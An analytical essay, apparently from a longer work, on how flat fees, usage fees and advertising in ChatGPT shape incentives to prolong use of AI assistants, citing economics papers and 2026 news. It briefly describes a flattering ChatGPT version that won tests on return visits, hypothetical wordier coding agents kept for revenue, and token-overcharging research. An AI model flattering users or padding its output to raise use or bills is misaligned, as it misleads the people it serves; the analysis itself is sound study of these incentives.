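- Flat fee: value = rise in P(user renews) × profit from a renewal − computing cost
- Usage fee: value = price − computing cost

Suppose that 100 extra messages cost $1 to answer. OpenAI's advertiser guide, *Ads in ChatGPT*, recommends a starting bid of $3 to $5 per click. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI's Ads Business Alone Hits $1B Annualized Revenue* cites an estimate by the analytics firm Similarweb that about 26% of ChatGPT's replies carry an ad. If people click on 1% of those ads, which is only a guess, the 100 messages bring in 100 × 0.26 × 0.01 × $3 = $0.78, or $1.30 at $5 per click. A subscriber pays $20 a month however much she writes,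 so the extra messages add no revenue, while a customer on a usage fee might pay $2 for them.

| How the company charges | Income from 100 extra messages | Gain or loss |
|---|---|---|
| Ads at $3 per click | $0.78 | −$0.22 |
| Ads at $5 per click | $1.30 | +$0.30 |
| $20 fee, renewal no likelier | $0 | −$1.00 |
| $20 fee, renewal 5 points likelier | $1.00 | $0 |
| $20 fee, renewal 10 points likelier | $2.00 | +$1.00 |
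| Usage fee | $2.00 | +$1.00 |

Under the flat fee, the messages recover their cost next month only if they raise the chance of renewal by more than five percentage points, which is a large effect for 100 messages. But the threshold depends on what a renewal is worth. If the subscriber's ordinary use costs $10 a month, one more month brings in $10 of profit, and the threshold rises to 10 points. If people who renew stay for ten months on average, a renewal brings in $100, and the threshold falls to one point.

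A flat subscription fee gives a company no reason to prolong conversations for their own sake, but a good reason to do whatever makes people renew. A usage fee directly rewards longer conversations. Advertising may or may not reward them, depending on whether an extra message earns more than it costs. A company that loses money on an extra message today could profit from it once computing gets cheaper or advertisers bid more.

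### Whether a flat fee ends engagement tuning

*Addictive Platforms* (Ichihashi and Kim, 2022), a Bank of Canada working paper, makes a formal argument for charging users. In the model, each platform chooses how addictive to make its service. A more addictive service is worth less to the user overall, but she gains more from each extra minute on it. So she prefers to join less addictive platforms, but once she has joined several, she spends more time on the more addictive ones. A platform that earns money from attention has to balance these two effects, whereas one that charges a price unrelated to attention gains nothing from addictiveness and so chooses none.

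Users can still be worse off when they pay. Suppose a user has two hours to divide between two services. Without addictive features, an hour on each is worth 6 to her, for a total of 12, and two hours on just one are worth 8. Each service can charge 4, the value she gains by using it alongside the other, so she pays 8 in total and is left with 4. If the services are free but addictive, an hour on each might be worth only 3, and two hours on one worth 6. She keeps all 6. Neither service can become more addictive without losing her, because she could do just as well with the other alone. Ichihashi and Kim prove that, in their model, users are always better off with the free services when they have a fixed amount of attention and at least two platforms compete for it.

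The recommender precedent concerns how platforms behave, and in the model they behave better when they charge users. But the model assumes that each user decides only once whether to join, whereas a real subscriber decides every month whether to renew. If habit makes her more likely to renew, the company still makes money from her attention.

Ichihashi and Kim give Netflix as an example of the kind of service they mean. Netflix carried no advertising until late 2022, yet it ranked its catalogue for each viewer and started the next episode automatically. A company funded by flat fees can therefore still build features that extend viewing. Autoplay doesn't show that Netflix made viewers worse off, since many of them want the next episode.

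Renewals are also slow to measure. If 90% of subscribers renew each month, a test needs about 14,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a change of one percentage point. A large company can easily find that many, but a two-week test would end before about half of the monthly bills came due. A company that wants a faster answer needs a proxy. Return visits are an obvious choice, so a subscription business can end up tracking the same metric as an advertising business. OpenAI said in *What we’re optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) that it cared less about time spent or clicks than about whether people had done what they came to do. It also said that it paid attention to whether they returned daily, weekly or monthly, and that it hoped people who found ChatGPT helpful would subscribe long term.

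### Paying by the token

Businesses that connect their own software to a model usually pay a fixed price for each token. *Is Your LLM Overcharging You?* (Artola Velasco, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025) points out that the customer sees the text but not how the model generated it, and that the same text can be divided into tokens in several ways. If a model generates "Damascus" as "Dam" and "ascus", the provider can instead report "Da", "ma", "s" and "cus" and bill for four tokens, which doubles the price of the word.

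If providers had to publish the probability of each token, customers could spot the crudest overcharging, because many of the splits that add tokens to the bill are very unlikely. Artola Velasco and colleagues prove that finding the longest plausible split is NP-hard, so no known method can do it efficiently in every case. But a provider can overcharge without finding the longest one. The researchers' algorithm splits a few tokens, checks whether the model could have generated the result, and reports the original tokens if it couldn't have. On 600 prompts to a small Llama model, the algorithm raised the bill by up to 11.2% when the model could choose from a wide range of tokens and by up to 0.28% when the range was narrower. The extra revenue can exceed the cost of the check.

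This would be overcharging by a company rather than optimization by an assistant, and the experiment shows only that it could be profitable. Artola Velasco and colleagues propose charging by the character, which removes any gain from splitting tokens. Longer answers would still earn more because they have more characters.

The incentive to produce longer outputs is more relevant to tuning. Suppose a provider charges $10 per million tokens and spends $4 generating them. A coding agent that finishes a task in 1 million tokens earns a profit of $6, and a version that takes 1.3 million earns $7.80. A selection process that favored higher revenue per task would keep the wordier version, even if no engineer had set out to build one. An agent trained only to get correct results might also become wordier, but that would be a side effect unless the company kept the version because customers paid more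 to use it.

Customers have some protection, because a business that compares the cost of finished work may switch to a rival when its bill for the task rises from $10 to $13. A wordy agent also brings in the extra revenue without changing anyone's beliefs or habits, and often nobody reads most of what it writes. Usage fees therefore encourage longer work but give providers little reason to influence people.

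### Advertising in ChatGPT

OpenAI began testing ads in the United States in February 2026, and by the end of August they were running in more than 40 countries, according to Mint's *OpenAI’s ad business hits $1 billion within 200 days*. The ads appear below ChatGPT's replies to people on the free plan and on Go, which costs $8 a month in the US. Subscribers to the Plus, Pro and business plans don't see them, and neither do users OpenAI identifies as under 18. Free users can turn ads off if they accept fewer free messages a day, OpenAI said when the test began. This fits the arithmetic above, since a free message without an ad brings in no direct revenue.

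Advertisers can pay for views or clicks, and can target people likely to buy. OpenAI picks ads through an auction that takes account of the bid and the ad's relevance to the conversation. If the user allows personalisation, OpenAI also draws on her wider use of ChatGPT. OpenAI's guide doesn't give the formula, but a common one multiplies the bid by a relevance score. If a shoe shop bids $5 per click with a relevance of 0.4, and a running club bids $4 with a relevance of 0.6, the club wins by 2.4 to 2.0. It pays about $3.33 per click, just enough to match the shop's score.

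This part of ChatGPT is a recommender in the ordinary sense, so the recommender precedent applies to it directly. It ranks candidate ads by their expected results, and OpenAI's automatic changes to ads could give it new candidates to rank.

ChatGPT's advertising business has grown quickly. According to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads Worldwide*, it passed an annualized rate of $100 million within six weeks of its US launch. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) put the rate at $1 billion on 31 August. EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026) reports that it was $2 billion before the holiday season and $3 billion after Cyber Monday. An annualized rate scales up recent sales to a full year, so a rate measured just after a shopping peak may not last. MediaPost's *ChatGPT Ads Reaches $1B* (2026) notes that agencies had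 complained of poor results days before OpenAI announced the $1 billion rate.

Advertising revenue of $3 billion a year is about $3 for each of ChatGPT's roughly one billion weekly users, or 25 cents a month. At a cent per message, that would pay for 25 messages a month. A year's subscription to ChatGPT Go costs $96. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026), a *Wall Street Journal* report, puts OpenAI's total annualized revenue at $50 billion at the end of November, so advertising would be about 6% of the total.

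OpenAI expects that share to rise. In April it told investors that advertising would bring in $100 billion by the end of the decade, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Says Ad Business Reaches $1 Billion Run Rate* (2026). Jacobs (2025) reported in *Sam Altman orders "code red" for ChatGPT* that OpenAI projected it would need about $200 billion in total revenue in 2030 to become profitable. If it reached both figures, about half its revenue would come from advertisers.

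### Promises about time and answers

Before first testing ads in ChatGPT, OpenAI published its advertising principles in *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026). It promised that ads would not influence ChatGPT's answers and that it would put users' trust and experience ahead of revenue. It also said that it does not "optimize for time spent in ChatGPT". Advisor Perspectives considers this last commitment harder to keep than the ones about ads and personal data.

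How hard the promise is to keep depends on the user's plan. For subscribers, it costs OpenAI almost nothing, because extra time under a flat fee adds expense but no revenue. For people who see ads, it will cost more as the ad income from a typical reply overtakes the cost of generating it. The promise also doesn't cover return visits, which OpenAI openly tracks. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* presents more frequent use as a sign that adoption is deepening.

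The promise about answers also has a gap. Even if ads don't affect any individual reply, advertising income could affect which version of the assistant OpenAI keeps. Suppose one version mentions products slightly more often, so that 30% of its replies carry an ad instead of 26%. If the ads are otherwise equally valuable, advertising income rises by about 15%, and an A/B test that counted revenue would favour this version. That would be emergent optimization in the full sense, since the model never saw an ad and nobody told it to mention products. There is no public evidence that OpenAI chooses versions by advertising income, but the promise as written does not clearly rule it out.

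Anthropic gives a similar example in *Claude is a space to think*, which explains why it keeps ads out of its assistant. A user says she has trouble sleeping. An assistant with no stake in advertising would explore causes such as stress or habits, while one that depends on ads would also have to consider whether it could sell her something. OpenAI's principles exclude ads near health topics, which protects her while the conversation stays on insomnia but means the company could earn ad revenue only if the conversation moved to a topic such as mattresses.

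Anthropic also argues that even ads kept separate from the answers would give a company a reason to get people to spend more time and return more often. Its income comes from business contracts and paid subscriptions, and it concludes that Claude's only incentive is to give a helpful answer. That may be true of commissions on running shoes, but it is too strong as a general claim, because a company that sells subscriptions also gains when people come back. Anthropic competes with OpenAI and has made the absence of ads a selling point. Forrester's *What Consumers Actually Think About Ads In ChatGPT* (2026) reports that Anthropic built a Super Bowl campaign on having no ads, and that Microsoft's Copilot carried ads before ChatGPT did.

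Anthropic has said that it would be open about its reasons if it had to revisit the policy. Other companies have reversed similar positions. Proserpio and Wilbur recall, for example, that Google's founders wrote in 1998 that search engines funded by advertising would be "inherently biased towards the advertisers". But Google took in $72.5 billion from advertising in the last quarter of 2024.

### Code red

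OpenAI's conduct before it had any advertising income helps show how much advertising matters. In a memo on 1 December 2025, its chief executive, Sam Altman, declared a "code red", the company's highest level of internal urgency, after Google's Gemini overtook OpenAI's models on several benchmarks. According to Jacobs, Altman postponed work on advertising, on health and shopping agents, and on a personal assistant called Pulse, and told staff to concentrate on personalisation, speed, reliability and the range of questions ChatGPT could answer.

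Postponing a new source of income to improve the product fits OpenAI's claim that users come before revenue. It also fits a plan to sell ads later, since ads are worth little without users, and OpenAI announced its advertising test 46 days after the memo. Faster and more reliable answers are improvements by almost any standard, but personalisation is more ambiguous, because it can mean remembering that someone is a vegetarian or learning what she likes to hear. Dr. Web's *OpenAI in der Krise*, a second-hand German account, says that Altman also called for better use of signals from users. That kind of training had contributed to the flattering GPT-4o update.

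In Ichihashi and Kim's model, competition can make services more or less addictive. When people have attention to spare, rivals make their services less addictive to attract them. When attention is scarce, a platform can gain time only by taking it from another, so competition makes services more addictive. Assistants used for work may be closer to the first case, since a better assistant can take on tasks that people used to do without one. Assistants used for companionship and entertainment compete for the same evening hours as television and social media.

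OpenAI has also had trouble keeping subscribers. It missed several monthly sales targets in early 2026 and its goal of a billion weekly users by the end of 2025, and cancellations remained a challenge, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Misses Its Own User and Sales Goals, WSJ Reports* (2026). By December, revenue had been flat for two months. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI makes revenue its ‘north star’ ahead of its planned IPO*, reports that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, then made "time-discounted revenue" the company's guiding measure. This seems to be in tension with January's promise to put trust and experience ahead of revenue, although a company may believe that trust brings in revenue over time.

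A measure of this kind usually has the form

revenue now + γ × revenue next period + γ² × revenue in the period after that + …

where γ is a discount factor like the one in reinforcement learning. Because later income counts, the measure penalises tricks that make people cancel in the spring. It also gives credit for slow changes in users that make them spend more in the spring. Which of the two matters more would depend on how OpenAI applies the measure to individual versions of ChatGPT, and it has not said.

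### How much advertising adds

OpenAI was under pressure to bring people back to ChatGPT before the product carried ads, so advertising did not create that pressure. In spring 2025, the flattering version known as HH won its test partly on return visits, and the memo that set a goal of 5% more daily users was written that October. ChatGPT had no ads until February 2026. One possible reason for the interest in return visits is that people who use an assistant more often may be more likely to subscribe. Another likely reason is that OpenAI was unprofitable and depended on frequent fundraising, and a growing audience helps a company attract investors even when it loses money on each free message.

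The source of revenue does affect which long conversations are profitable. Under a flat fee, long conversations cost the provider money, while a usage fee makes long outputs profitable and advertising favours conversations that lead towards a purchase. A company that funds its assistant with ads near shopping questions has no direct reason to prolong a lonely person's late-night chat, because few advertisers would bid to appear there and OpenAI's rules may exclude them anyway. A company that sells subscriptions to a companion app might have a stronger reason, if those chats are why people renew. Whether a product carries advertising is therefore a poor guide to whether it will encourage attachment.

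How a company earns revenue also affects how much it loses by correcting a fault. Suppose removing an assistant's habit of flattering users reduces use by 100 messages per person per month. At the prices in the table, a company that charges a flat fee saves $1 per person, unless enough people cancel. One that sells ads at $5 per click loses 30 cents, and one that charges for usage loses $1. Regulators can give companies a reason to correct faults that doesn't depend on revenue. In August 2026, the European Union placed ChatGPT under the strictest tier of its Digital Services Act, which requires OpenAI to identify and reduce risks, including those to users' mental well-being.

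But these savings and losses affect the decision only if the company counts them when it compares versions. If flattery was bringing people back, removing it would reduce return visits whether the company relied on advertising, subscriptions or usage fees. A company that judged the change by return visits would therefore keep the flattery, even if it sold subscriptions and would save money by removing it.
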